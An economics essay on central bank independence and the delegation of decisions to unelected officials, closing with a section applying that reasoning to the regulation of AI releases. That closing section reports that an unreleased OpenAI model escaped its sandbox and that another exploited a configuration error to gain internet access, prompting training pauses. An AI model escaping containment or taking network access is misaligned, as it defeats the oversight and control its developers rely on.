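In 2001, Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger reviewed these challenges in their survey *Central Bank Independence* and concluded that the negative relationship with inflation was "quite robust". In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan tested this by pooling the results of 59 studies, which can show whether journals have favoured striking results. If small studies with weak results have gone unpublished, the published small studies will report larger effects than the large ones. Klomp and de Haan found clear signs of this bias, but independence still lowered inflation after they corrected for it.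 The early studies therefore probably exaggerated a real effect.

### Countries that changed their laws

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same country before and after a reform, because the public's constant hatred of inflation cannot explain why inflation fell in one particular year.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, studied 40 reforms in 52 countries between 1972 and 2005. They expected reform to matter most in countries where politicians are moderately restrained. Where courts, parliaments and elections already restrain politicians well, inflation is usually moderate, so a new law can do little to lower it. Inflation in the United Kingdom, for example, was already low when the Bank of England became independent in the late 1990s. Where nothing restrains politicians, they can ignore the law. In 1995, under pressure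 from the International Monetary Fund, Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence and the single goal of controlling inflation. By 2008 it had one of the worst hyperinflations in history.

The results broadly matched this expectation. Inflation fell after reform in countries with intermediate restraints on the executive, and reform had no apparent effect in countries with the strongest restraints. The evidence is less clear for countries with the weakest restraints. Inflation fell there in some of the calculations, and Acemoglu and colleagues could not show statistically that reform had a smaller effect than in the middle group.

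Acemoglu and colleagues also found a drawback that the Rogoff model leaves out, which they call the seesaw effect. A government that can no longer print money to reward its supporters may pay them from the budget instead. In the 1970s Colombia's president, Misael Pastrana, broadened his support after a disputed election by directing the central bank to give easy credit to favoured firms, and inflation rose. Ernesto Samper needed support in the mid-1990s, after it emerged that he had taken money from the Cali drug cartel, but by then the central bank was independent. He raised public sector wages and military spending, and the central bank kept monetary policy tight to offset the effect on prices. Across countries in the middle group, government spending tended to rise after reform, though the evidence for this is weaker than for inflation.

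Even studies of reforms don't establish whether independence causes inflation to fall. Romelli found that countries are more likely to strengthen independence after inflation above 20 per cent, or after taking a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Inflation that high often falls later even without a new law, and the loans usually come with other conditions. Argentina linked its currency to the dollar shortly before it made its central bank independent in the early 1990s, and inflation had begun to fall before the reform. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations and attribute any effect to the whole package of measures.

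Later panel studies, which follow many countries year by year, have found more evidence that legal independence goes with lower inflation in poorer countries. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) followed up to 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found this link, especially in democracies. Their result conflicts with that of Cukierman and colleagues. One likely reason is that the earlier sample ended in 1989, before most developing countries had reformed their laws, so the newer studies cover many more reforms.

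### When politicians press the central bank

Studies of central bank laws cannot show the effects of informal pressure, such as a president telephoning the governor. Carola Binder measured government pressure on central banks by looking for signs of it in reports on individual countries. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) reports that on average 10 per cent of central banks faced such pressure, and that those countries had higher and more persistent inflation.

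Halac and Yared offer a reason why even brief political pressure can have lasting effects. In their model, the public sees inflation but not how hard politicians are pushing the central bank. The best arrangement the bank can sustain is a ceiling on inflation, backed by the public's threat to expect high inflation if the bank breaks it. Under extreme pressure, the bank breaks the ceiling anyway. The public then expects high inflation even after the pressure ends, until a spell of sufficiently high inflation restores the earlier arrangement. The threat deters the bank only if the public sometimes carries it out, so in this model a later governor who did nothing wrong still faces high expected inflation.

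Thomas Drechsel (2024) used US presidents' archived records to count their personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Historians have documented that, before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pushed the Federal Reserve's chair, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose. Drechsel used this episode to separate political pressure from other reasons for contact, and then estimated the effects of pressure over the whole period. He estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raised the price level by more than 8 per cent but did not raise output.

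The inflation bias predicts this pattern. But the estimate depends heavily on the Nixon case, and the early 1970s also brought the end of fixed exchange rates, wage and price controls, and an oil shock.

Turkey is the clearest recent example. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who argues that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the last, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the interest rate by 2 percentage points. Ağbal's successor cut the rate from 19 to 14 per cent in the final months of 2021, while inflation was rising. The lira lost more than 40 per cent of its value against the dollar that year, and official inflation reached about 85 per cent in October 2022. After the 2023 election Erdoğan appointed new officials, who had raised the rate to 50 per cent by March 2024.

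Energy prices explain only a small part of Turkey's inflation, because they rose everywhere in 2022 and euro area inflation peaked below 11 per cent. Turkish law named price stability as the central bank's main objective throughout. To get around it, Erdoğan needed only the power to replace the governor, which supports the earlier argument that the rules on dismissal matter most.

### Whether independent central bankers are more averse to inflation

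The second claim, that independent central bankers are stricter about inflation than the public, is much harder to test. The usual indices cannot settle it because they combine freedom from politicians with a legal duty to put price stability first. As Debelle and Fischer point out, counting that duty as independence comes close to assuming the result.

Cukierman and colleagues scored the banks' legal objectives separately, as a measure of what they say Rogoff called conservative bias. This score did not help explain inflation in any group of countries. In the industrial countries, the rules limiting loans to the government accounted for the whole effect of the legal index. Those rules reduce the pressure on the bank but do not specify its preferences. This favours McCallum's view that protection from pressure matters more than conservative bias, although an objective written in law may not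 reflect what the governor wants.

Other economists have tried to infer central banks' preferences from their behaviour. They assume that a central bank minimises a loss function like the one in the model, observe how it moves interest rates when inflation and output change, and work out which weights would make those moves optimal. Richard Dennis did this for the Federal Reserve in 2006. For the period after Paul Volcker became chair in 1979, he estimated an inflation target of about 1.4 per cent, but his estimate of the weight on output was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

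Even a precise estimate of how strongly a central bank reacts to inflation would be hard to interpret. The bank may react strongly because it dislikes inflation, or because it believes that delay would make inflation harder to reduce later. To call the bank conservative in Rogoff's sense, a researcher would also need to know how much weight the public puts on inflation.

Davide Debortoli, Jinill Kim, Jesper Lindé and Ricardo Nunes estimated what that weight should be in *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (2019). They used a standard model of the US economy to find the simple loss function that would lead a central bank to serve households best. It put at least as much weight on output as on inflation, which is many times the weight on output that economists had commonly assumed. One reason is that wages in the model adjust slowly, so swings in output signal harmful mismatches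 in the labour market that price inflation alone does not reflect.

This result is compatible with Rogoff's because Debortoli and colleagues mainly consider a central bank that can commit to its plans, whereas Rogoff's bias helps only one that cannot. Their result still makes the choice of banker more important. A public that cares more about output has more to gain from a biased banker, as Eijffinger and Hoeberichts found, but it also suffers more after a shock if that banker neglects output.

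### The inflation of 2021 to 2026

Inflation surged after the pandemic even in countries whose central banks had high scores for legal independence. It peaked at 9.1 per cent in the United States in June 2022 and at 10.6 per cent in the euro area that October. Independence did not prevent the surge, which nearly all rich countries shared. The model does not imply that it would, since even a conservative banker lets prices rise somewhat after a supply shock.

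The timing of the response is more informative. The Federal Reserve did not begin raising interest rates until March 2022, when inflation was close to 8 per cent, and the European Central Bank waited until July. That is late for officials obsessed with inflation, but many of them had expected it to pass quickly, and an inflation-averse banker with a bad forecast can act as late as one who worries about jobs. The episode is therefore weak evidence against the second claim.

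Inflation then came down with less unemployment than the German experience of the 1980s would suggest. In the United States it fell from 9.1 to 3 per cent in the year to June 2023, while unemployment stayed at 3.6 per cent. Public trust in the Federal Reserve may have helped by keeping people's expectations of future inflation low. But supply chains were also recovering and energy prices were falling, which lowers inflation under any central bank. Bringing inflation down the rest of the way has proved harder, and in October 2026 the US rate was still above the 2 per cent target.

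High inflation has also made independence a political target. In October 2022 Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin, shared a complaint about central banks that "protect their credibility by driving economies into recession". *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) reports that few governments have acted on such complaints by changing the law. It counts 35 reforms that increased independence between 2016 and September 2023, and 7 that reduced it. But Garriga, whose data cover more countries, points to many reforms in the past two decades that weakened central banks, as Eijffinger and de Haan note in their 2026 update of *Central Bank Independence*. Neither count would include Trump's attempt to remove Cook, because he made it without changing the Federal Reserve Act.

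## Which decisions suit elected politicians and which suit independent officials

Governments have reason to break promises outside monetary policy too. A government can promise low taxes on new factories and raise the taxes once firms have built them, much as it can create inflation once unions have signed their contracts. Yet almost no country lets independent officials set its taxes. Blinder suggested in 1997 that an agency modelled on a central bank could take over parts of tax policy, and the Business Council of Australia made a similar proposal in 1999, but politicians have kept these powers.

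In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini ask which decisions a society should leave to politicians and which to independent officials. They assume that politicians and officials are equally able and selfish, and differ only in whom they have to impress. Politicians have to impress voters at the next election, while officials have to impress other professionals and possible employers, who judge them by how well they have done the job the law gave them.

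### How hard each of them works

In the model, the result of a policy is the sum of the policymaker's ability, his effort and luck. He chooses his effort before he knows how good he is at this task. The public sees the result but can't tell how much of it came from ability, effort or luck.

If a government could pay officials by results, it could get the right amount of effort from them and would never need a politician. Walsh's fine for inflation is such a contract, and it works because inflation is a single number that anyone can look up. Alesina and Tabellini assume that such contracts won't work for most policies because the goals are too many and too hard to measure, so politicians and officials work for indirect rewards instead.

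The official wants people to think him able. This may get him a better job later, or he may care about his reputation for its own sake, as Alan Greenspan presumably did after he retired as chair of the Federal Reserve. Economists call this motive career concerns. When a result is better than expected, observers credit part of the surprise to ability and the rest to luck. The part they credit to ability is

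s²/(s² + m²)

where s² is the variance of ability among possible policymakers and m² is the variance of luck. If people differ little in ability, a good result was probably luck and does little for the official's reputation. One more unit of effort improves his reputation by this fraction of a unit, and he keeps working harder until the next unit costs him more than that. Observers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. But he can't slacken, because they would take the worse result as a sign of low ability.

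The politician wants to win the next election. Voters compare his result with what they would expect from a rival of average ability, so extra effort helps him only if it carries him past that mark. One more unit of effort raises his chance of re-election by about

0.4/√(s² + m²)

which is the height of the bell curve at its midpoint. The more ability and luck vary, the less likely it is that the contest will be close enough for his effort to decide it.

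In the table's example, the variance of luck is 1, as are the value of office to the politician and the value of a unit of reputation to the official. Effort lowers a policymaker's payoff by half the square of the effort. Each one's effort then equals the number his formula gives.

| Spread of ability, s | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
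| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The politician works harder on simple tasks, where ability varies little. The official works harder on difficult tasks because he has more to gain from seeming able, though he is no abler than the politician. The point at which the official starts to work harder depends on the rewards. If office were worth three times as much to the politician, the politician's effort at an ability spread of 1 would be 0.85, above the official's 0.50. Whatever the rewards, more uncertainty about ability raises the official's effort and lowers the politician's.

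Both the official and the politician put in less effort when luck has more influence on results. At a spread of 1, if the standard deviation of luck rises from 1 to 3, the official's effort falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and the politician's from 0.28 to 0.13. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor information about performance doesn't by itself favour either one. But they note that an official's professional peers may understand a technical job better than voters do. If peers could discount most of the luck and voters could not, the official would still put in 0.50 while the politician put in 0.13.

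This matches much of what governments do. Specialists manage the public debt and regulate utilities, and in the United Kingdom the government chooses the inflation target while the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Foreign policy doesn't fit, because elected leaders run it nearly everywhere even though it is difficult and nobody knows in advance who will be good at it.

### Changing wishes, lobbies and losers

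In a sequel, *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) considered policies with several goals. For these, the public does better with politicians if its own wishes may change, if policies affect one another, or if people who lose from a policy need compensation. It does better with officials if the government is prone to break its plans or neglect the long run, or if powerful interests have a lot at stake. The reasoning comes from a working paper of the same title, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), on which both articles are based.

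Foreign policy is an exception because the public's wishes change. A politician follows voters as they change their minds, but the law has to set an independent official's goal before anyone knows what the public will want. American voters suddenly wanted a different foreign policy after 11 September 2001, and an official with a mandate from the 1990s would have kept pursuing the old one. The official's greater effort can still make up for some of these mistakes. In the example with a spread of 1, he puts in 0.50 and the politician 0.28, so the official serves the public better on average if his fixed goal turns out to be right more than 56 per cent of the time. Voters who dislike risk would want it to be right more often than that.

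Instrument independence, as in New Zealand and the United Kingdom, reduces this problem because politicians can revise the goal. It works less well in foreign policy, because politicians would have to revise the goal so often that they would in effect be giving orders.

Alesina and Tabellini propose solving time inconsistency by giving an official a narrow job, whereas Rogoff proposed choosing an official who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A politician who needs votes has to give people what they want at the time, including a little surprise inflation after they have signed their contracts. An official who is legally judged on inflation alone, with unemployment left to the government, gains nothing from surprising anyone.

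Such an official has no reason to care about output, so he would do more harm than good when shocks are large, like Rogoff's banker who cares only about inflation. Alesina and Tabellini's model contains no shocks of this kind, so it leaves out this drawback of a narrow mandate.

Officials also tend to take a longer view. Many have terms longer than an election cycle, and they can be blamed for a short-sighted decision years later, when voters may have forgotten a politician's part in it. But officials can sometimes prevent short-sighted policy without making the decision themselves. If a government hides a growing deficit in its pension accounts, an independent auditor who reveals it allows voters to judge the government correctly. The European Commission does something similar when it reports that a member state has exceeded the European Union's deficit limits. Advice achieved nothing for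 Rogoff's government, but it helps here because voters don't know what their government is doing.

A lobby can legally influence a politician by paying for his campaign, but to influence an official it has to bribe him and risk a scandal. Officials therefore resist lobbies better than politicians do in countries with honest courts, especially if campaign money sways many voters, but not where bribery usually goes unpunished. Alesina and Tabellini also mention in a footnote that a company can offer a regulator a lucrative job after he leaves office. This problem deserves more than a footnote, because the hope of a better job is what makes the official in their model work hard. If the firms he regulates are the most likely to hire him, that hope gives him a reason to please them.

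Decisions that call for compensating the losers tend to suit elected politicians. Suppose a new highway would benefit a large majority but lower the value of nearby houses. A politician who needs the homeowners' votes will put together a package that compensates them. An official told to build the best possible highway would probably build a better one but leave the homeowners to bear the loss. A law could require him to compensate people, but it could hardly list in advance everyone a project might harm.

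### Dividing money between voters

Tax and welfare policy largely decide who gets what, and the model's answer is less clear here. Suppose a policy produces a sum of money for three voters. The politician needs two votes, so he gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Those two expect him to do the same again. They don't know whom his rival would favour, so they expect a third from her on average, and they will keep the politician even if he is somewhat below average.

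If average ability is 3 with a spread of 1, and luck plays no part, the politician's effort falls from 0.40 to 0.22 when he gains control of how the total is divided. His chance of re-election rises from 50 to 86 per cent. The official works as hard as before, because observers judge him by the total, not by how he divides it.

Voters who don't yet know whether they will be in the majority would therefore prefer an official, as long as the law can require him to divide the money fairly and he obeys. If he might divide it arbitrarily, voters who dislike risk may prefer the politician, who always gives a share to two people out of three. In 2004 Alesina and Tabellini thought the official was more likely to be arbitrary. By 2007 they had some evidence against this from India, where a non-political Finance Commission and a Planning Commission that included politicians both distributed money to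 the states. Stuti Khemani found that the non-political commission kept closer to the stated aims of fairness. Her evidence covers one country and one kind of transfer, with criteria such as relative poverty that can be written into law, and few questions of taxation are that simple.

### Why politicians give away the wrong powers

The analysis so far assumes that a disinterested planner divides up the tasks. In practice, politicians decide what to delegate, and *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) examines what they would choose.

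In the model, voters have no reason to punish a politician who keeps a task that an official would do better, because his rival would keep it too. If voters are indifferent to risk, his chance of re-election is one half whatever he delegates. He therefore hands over work that takes effort and brings him little, and keeps whatever gives him money, favours or influence.

Politicians also gain from holding several powers at once. Each voter has only one vote, so voters can't reject a politician's immigration policy while approving his tax policy, and he can work less on both. This biases politicians against delegation in general. They have a particular reason to keep control over how money is divided among voters, because it helps them so much at elections.

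Lobbying can lead a politician either to keep a decision or to delegate it. When several industries compete for favours, as they do over import tariffs, he can collect campaign money from all of them, so he wants to keep the decision. When a single strong lobby dominates a field, it can bargain hard and leave him with little, so he may as well hand the decision to an independent regulator. This may help explain why trade policy stays political while many countries have independent regulators for single industries.

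Politicians also have some reason to delegate risky policies. Voters who dislike risk prefer a politician whose ability they know to an untested rival. They learn more about his ability from a safe task than from one in which luck matters, so he can improve his chances of re-election by keeping the safe task and delegating the risky one. An official also then takes the blame if the risky policy fails. But the politician has to work harder when voters can see what he is doing.

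Alesina and Tabellini think monetary policy fits this description because economists disagree about its effects and a central bank makes a convenient scapegoat in a recession. The arrangement can benefit the public too. National politicians in Europe sometimes publicly blame the European Commission for unpopular measures that they privately welcome. But voters still hold a politician responsible if he keeps a say in the policy, which may be why governments so rarely delegate small technical parts of tax policy.

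Central banks may therefore owe some of their independence to politicians' wish to avoid blame. This doesn't weaken the case for independence, because a good arrangement can have selfish origins, but it makes the present division of tasks poor evidence of which division is best. For example, the lack of independent tax authorities doesn't show that they would fail.

### Officials who want something different

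The official in these papers has no opinions about policy, while Rogoff's banker has strong opinions about inflation and no career to think about. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), study policymakers who have aims of their own and may also want to stay in office. They call a policymaker who faces re-election a "politician" and one who does not a "judge", a term that covers any official whose decisions hardly affect whether he keeps his job, including many appointed administrators.

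The model has two successive decisions, each between two options. Voters believe one option is more likely to be best for them, and they are right with probability p, which is at least one half. The officeholder knows which option is best for voters. He prefers that option with probability g, and otherwise he prefers the other.

If voters make both decisions by referendum, they get 2p of them right on average. A judge follows his own aims both times and gets 2g right on average.

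A politician who cares more about office than about the decision picks the popular option in the first period, whether or not it is right, because voters will then re-elect him. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. In the second period he faces no further election and does what he wants, so the expected total is p + g. This is halfway between the totals for the referendum and the judge, so it can never beat the better of them. A politician who cares more about the decision follows his own aims from the start. Voters vote him out if he chooses the unpopular option, which removes some politicians with the wrong aims, and the expected total is g[1 + g + 2p(1 − g)].

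| Who decides | Technical question, reliable officials (p = 0.6, g = 0.8) | Familiar question, less reliable officials (p = 0.9, g = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| A judge | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| A politician who cares more about office | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| A politician who cares more about the decision | 1.63 | 1.39 |

The judge does better than the pandering politician whenever g is larger than p. The value of p is lower for technical questions, because voters lack the specialised knowledge to answer them, and higher for questions voters have often faced before, including many about basic values. A politician who cares more about the decision than about re-election always does better than the judge, because voters can remove him. Maskin and Tirole infer that politicians should make the most serious decisions, such as whether to go to war, because they are then likely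 to care more about their legacy than about another term.

In this version, voters don't find out before the election whether the first decision was right. If they were very likely to find out, even a politician with the wrong aims would choose the right option to keep his job, and elections would work well. Slow results therefore strengthen the case for officials who don't face election. For example, a government that cuts interest rates a year before an election can face voters after jobs have increased but before most of the inflation arrives.

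Unelected officials also have more reason to study a question. If research is costly, it is worthwhile for a judge whenever the popular option might well be wrong. A politician who learns that the popular option is wrong must risk his job to act on that knowledge, so he does less research and spends his money on opinion polls instead. A majority with a shared interest may also use elections to harm a minority. Maskin and Tirole find that judges do best when this danger is large, and politicians when it is moderate.

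In the model, an official who wants something different from the public only does harm. The judge's score is 2g, so the ally principle holds. This doesn't contradict Rogoff, because nobody in the model acts in advance on a forecast of the decision, as unions do in his. Maskin and Tirole only briefly mention Rogoff's literature, which they describe as using bankers with different preferences to make commitments to markets.

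In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters also don't know whether their official shares their aims, and if he doesn't, he wants the opposite of what is good for them. In Rogoff's model, the government knows which way its banker is biased and by how much, and chooses him for that bias. A government that misjudged him could end up protecting someone who cares less about inflation than the public does. Appointing a deliberately biased official therefore makes sense only if other people act on what they expect him to do and the government can tell roughly what his bias is.

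### Elected and appointed officials compared

In the United States, some states and cities elect officials whom others appoint, so researchers can compare how the two behave.

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that households paid less for electricity in states that elected the regulators of electricity companies, as Maskin and Tirole report. One explanation is that an election for regulators lets voters choose candidates based on electricity prices alone. In a governor's race, schools and taxes matter far more, so a governor who appoints regulators friendly to the companies loses few votes over it. On this view, elected regulators serve the public better.

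Alesina and Tabellini read the same finding as a sign of short-sightedness. If low prices leave companies with less to invest, customers will have a worse electricity supply later. Evidence on prices alone can't settle which view is right, because both predict low prices now. States also don't choose their rules at random. Guerriero (2008), in *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies*, models this choice and predicts that states are more likely to switch to elections when their regulators and judges are less efficient at finding out firms' costs. Some of the difference in prices could therefore come from the conditions that led a state to hold elections.

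City treasurers provide a clearer test. They manage a city's debt, which is a technical job, and the interest rate the city pays is a fairly good measure of how well they do it. Alexander Whalley studied Californian cities in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013) and estimated that appointing the treasurer instead of electing one reduced a city's borrowing costs by 13 to 23 per cent. Nearly everyone in a city gains from cheaper borrowing, so this is more clearly an improvement than a change in electricity prices would be. Alesina and Tabellini's first model would also predict this result for a difficult task that few voters can judge.

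In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied Pennsylvania trial judges, who have to win a vote to stay in office. In 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s, they found that judges gave longer sentences as their next vote came closer. They attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of about 30 to 45 days per case.

These judges had learned nothing new about crime as the vote approached, so the longer sentences look like pandering, but that doesn't show which sentences were right. Elections improved the judges' decisions for a while if judges are normally more lenient than the public wants and the public is right, but made them worse if voters notice only the lenient sentences that go wrong.

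Other research on courts is mixed. Besley and Abigail Payne found that people file more employment discrimination charges in states whose judges face re-election, and fewest where judges have life terms. But work by Henning Bohn, Robert Inman and Andrew Hanssen suggests that elected judges can be more independent than appointed ones. An appointed judge who needs the governor to reappoint him has a reason to please the governor. The length of a judge's term and the rules for renewing it probably matter as much for independence as who first chose him.

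### Tucker's tests for handing power to officials

An arrangement can give good results and still be hard to justify in a democracy. Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, takes up this problem in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). Every institution sometimes fails badly, he argues, so citizens need reasons to accept it that don't depend on its latest results. His main conditions for insulating an agency from everyday politics are as follows:

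- The legislature can state the agency's goal clearly enough for the public to check whether the agency meets it.
- Society has fairly settled preferences about that goal.
- Elected politicians could not credibly commit to the goal themselves.
- The agency's tools can be expected to work, and experts outside the agency can judge how it uses them.
- The agency does not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.

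Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, explains why the first condition matters. A promise to pursue something vague commits nobody, because any decision can be made to fit it. Legislators should also be able to explain the arrangement to voters. Tucker expects that most could explain why low and stable inflation is good, but doubts they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, which most formulas for setting interest rates require but nobody can observe. He therefore prefers a law that fixes the goal to one that fixes the formula.

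Tucker also relies on Alesina and Tabellini to explain why an official would stick to the goal, which the theory of time inconsistency leaves open. He says officials value the esteem of their peers and the public more than short-term popularity or their next job. This works only in a society that still honours people for doing such a job faithfully, and he makes that a condition too.

Tucker also makes an argument for central bank independence that doesn't depend on the inflation bias. In a constitutional democracy, a government has to ask the legislature for taxes. A president or prime minister who controlled the creation of money could instead use inflation to pay for spending or shrink the public debt. Tucker concludes that the elected executive is the last body that should have this power. The legislature keeps the right to change the central bank's mandate or abolish its independence.

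The Federal Reserve only partly meets Tucker's standards. It chose its inflation target after private discussions with members of Congress, and Tucker thinks it should have consulted the public. He doubts that Congress will write a clearer mandate, because its members can avoid blame by keeping it vague. Alesina and Tabellini expect similar behavior from politicians who delegate.

The last condition is the hardest for a central bank to meet. Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, warned in 1936 that delegating broad discretion was "utterly inappropriate in the money field". Tucker accepts that a burst of surprise inflation moves wealth from lenders to borrowers, and that a central bank can favor some firms over others when it lends to banks in a crisis. He would have the legislature settle any large effects of this kind when it writes the mandate, and keep the central bank's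 financial operations as small and simple as possible.

The philosopher Peter Dietsch argued in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2020) that central banks can't meet the condition. Monetary policy always affects who gains and who loses, and this became hard to ignore after 2008, when central banks bought large quantities of bonds to support their economies. These purchases raise the prices of bonds and shares, which mostly belong to richer households. The Bank of England estimated in 2012 that the richest 5 per cent of British households held 40 per cent of the financial assets whose prices its purchases had supported. The purchases probably also saved jobs, many of them held by people with few assets, so the overall effect on inequality is uncertain. Dietsch's objection applies whether inequality rises or falls, because unelected officials are choosing between groups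 in both cases.

The objection also applies to Rogoff's proposal. His model gives the whole public one set of preferences, so a sterner banker makes everyone better or worse off together. In a real recession, a sterner banker protects people with savings at the expense of those who lose their jobs. In choosing how much weight to put on output, he is partly deciding which of them should bear the loss. Tucker's answer would be adequate if legislatures fixed that weight, but hardly any do. A list of approved exceptions, like New Zealand's, comes closer to fixing it than the American mandate does.

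If politicians set interest rates again, their decisions would create winners and losers too. A politician who decides how money is divided also has a reason to favour the voters he needs, as in Alesina and Tabellini's three-voter example. Dietsch's objection is therefore a stronger argument for more precise mandates, and for legislatures that revisit them, than against independence.

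## Whether the argument carries over to releasing powerful AI systems

Rogoff's argument starts from a government that cannot keep its promise of low inflation. The argument carries over to AI only if somebody there has a similar promise they cannot keep. Otherwise the ally principle applies, and the best person to decide whether to release an AI system is a capable official who shares the public's aims. A safety-leaning body, which gives the harms of AI more weight relative to its benefits than the public does, would then make some decisions the public dislikes, with no offsetting benefit.

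### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The clearest broken promise so far is Anthropic's. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. In September 2023 it adopted a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The central commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

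Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had judged it "currently not possible" to protect a model from theft by the most capable states. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which in monetary policy would be called discretion.

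According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the Odysseus image that Kovner used for central banks. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Some people had relied on the old pledge. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The research organisation GovAI took a milder view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice.

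The episode only partly resembles the flood plain example, in which the government gives up its threat because families have predicted that it will and have built their houses. Anthropic gave up its pledge because its competitors carried on, and they would presumably have done so whatever it promised. Each company might accept a limit if all the others did, but none wants to be the only one. A law that binds every company solves that problem, even if the official enforcing it has exactly the public's priorities.

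The timing of Anthropic's policy change does fit time inconsistency. Anthropic met the earlier safeguards with reasonable effort, then rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which compliance might have been impossible. A sceptic could have predicted in 2023 that the pledge would last only while it was easy to keep. But the US government has never promised to block unsafe models, so it has had no such promise to break.

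### Pauses that no law required

The companies' behaviour later in 2026 is evidence on the other side. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

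In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

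Anthropic then postponed the training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to any incident. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build a better one.

Barro and Gordon's reputation mechanism could explain this restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He claims that other companies soon take more interest in those practices. Investors also did not punish the delay, since Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

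Still, the pauses are a mild test. OpenAI's came just after incidents, when a company has most reason to look careful. Both companies kept releasing leading models, and Anthropic launched two in November, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out. Postponing a model that doesn't exist yet is also easier than holding back a finished one while a rival sells something similar. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

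The pauses show that developers take some care voluntarily, but the dropped pledge shows that they won't promise to take more care than their competitors do. Neither settles whether a public regulator could keep a promise to refuse a careless release.

### When a regulator gives way

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates. Releasing a new AI system is worth 10 to society, of which 6 goes to the developer. A serious accident would cost society 100 and the developer nothing. The chance of an accident is 8 per cent, or 2 per cent if the developer first spends 3 on precautions. The developer decides whether to spend the money, and a regulator then sees the system and approves or refuses its release.

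Society gains 10 − 8 = 2 from a careless release and 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 from a careful one. A regulator with society's weights would like to promise to refuse any careless release. But once a careless system exists, approving it is worth 2 and refusing it is worth 0, so he approves it. The developer can foresee this. It keeps 6 without the care and only 3 with it, so it skips the care, and society gets 2.

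Suppose the regulator counts expected harm w times as heavily as society does. He approves a careless system only if 10 − 8w is above zero, so w must be below 1.25. He approves a careful one if 10 − 2w is above zero, so w must be below 5. If w is between 1.25 and 5, the developer has to take care to get its system approved, and society gets 5. If w is above 5, the regulator refuses every system and society gets nothing.

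The example so far includes nothing like Rogoff's shocks, so it gives no reason to prefer a moderate bias to a strong one. Suppose that for half of all systems care reduces the risk only to 5 per cent, and that the developer knows in advance which systems these are. For these systems, care has no net benefit to society, because it costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 3. Society gains 2 from releasing such a system, with or without care, but a regulator with w above 2 refuses them all.

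| Regulator's harm weight, w | What the developer does | Value if care always works well | Average value if care works poorly in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Releases without care | 2 | 2 |
| 1.25 to 2 | Takes care and releases | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 to 5 | Takes care and releases only if the risk falls to 2 per cent | 5 | 2.5 |
| Above 5 | Releases nothing | 0 | 0 |

The best bias is strong but limited, as Rogoff found for central bankers. It also does less harm here. Rogoff's banker responds too weakly to every shock, so any bias does some damage. This regulator only approves or refuses a system, and with a weight between 1.25 and 2 he never refuses one that society would want after the developer has taken care. However, the government has to know these limits. If it appoints someone with a weight of 2.1 instead of 1.9, the average value falls from 3.5 to 2.5.

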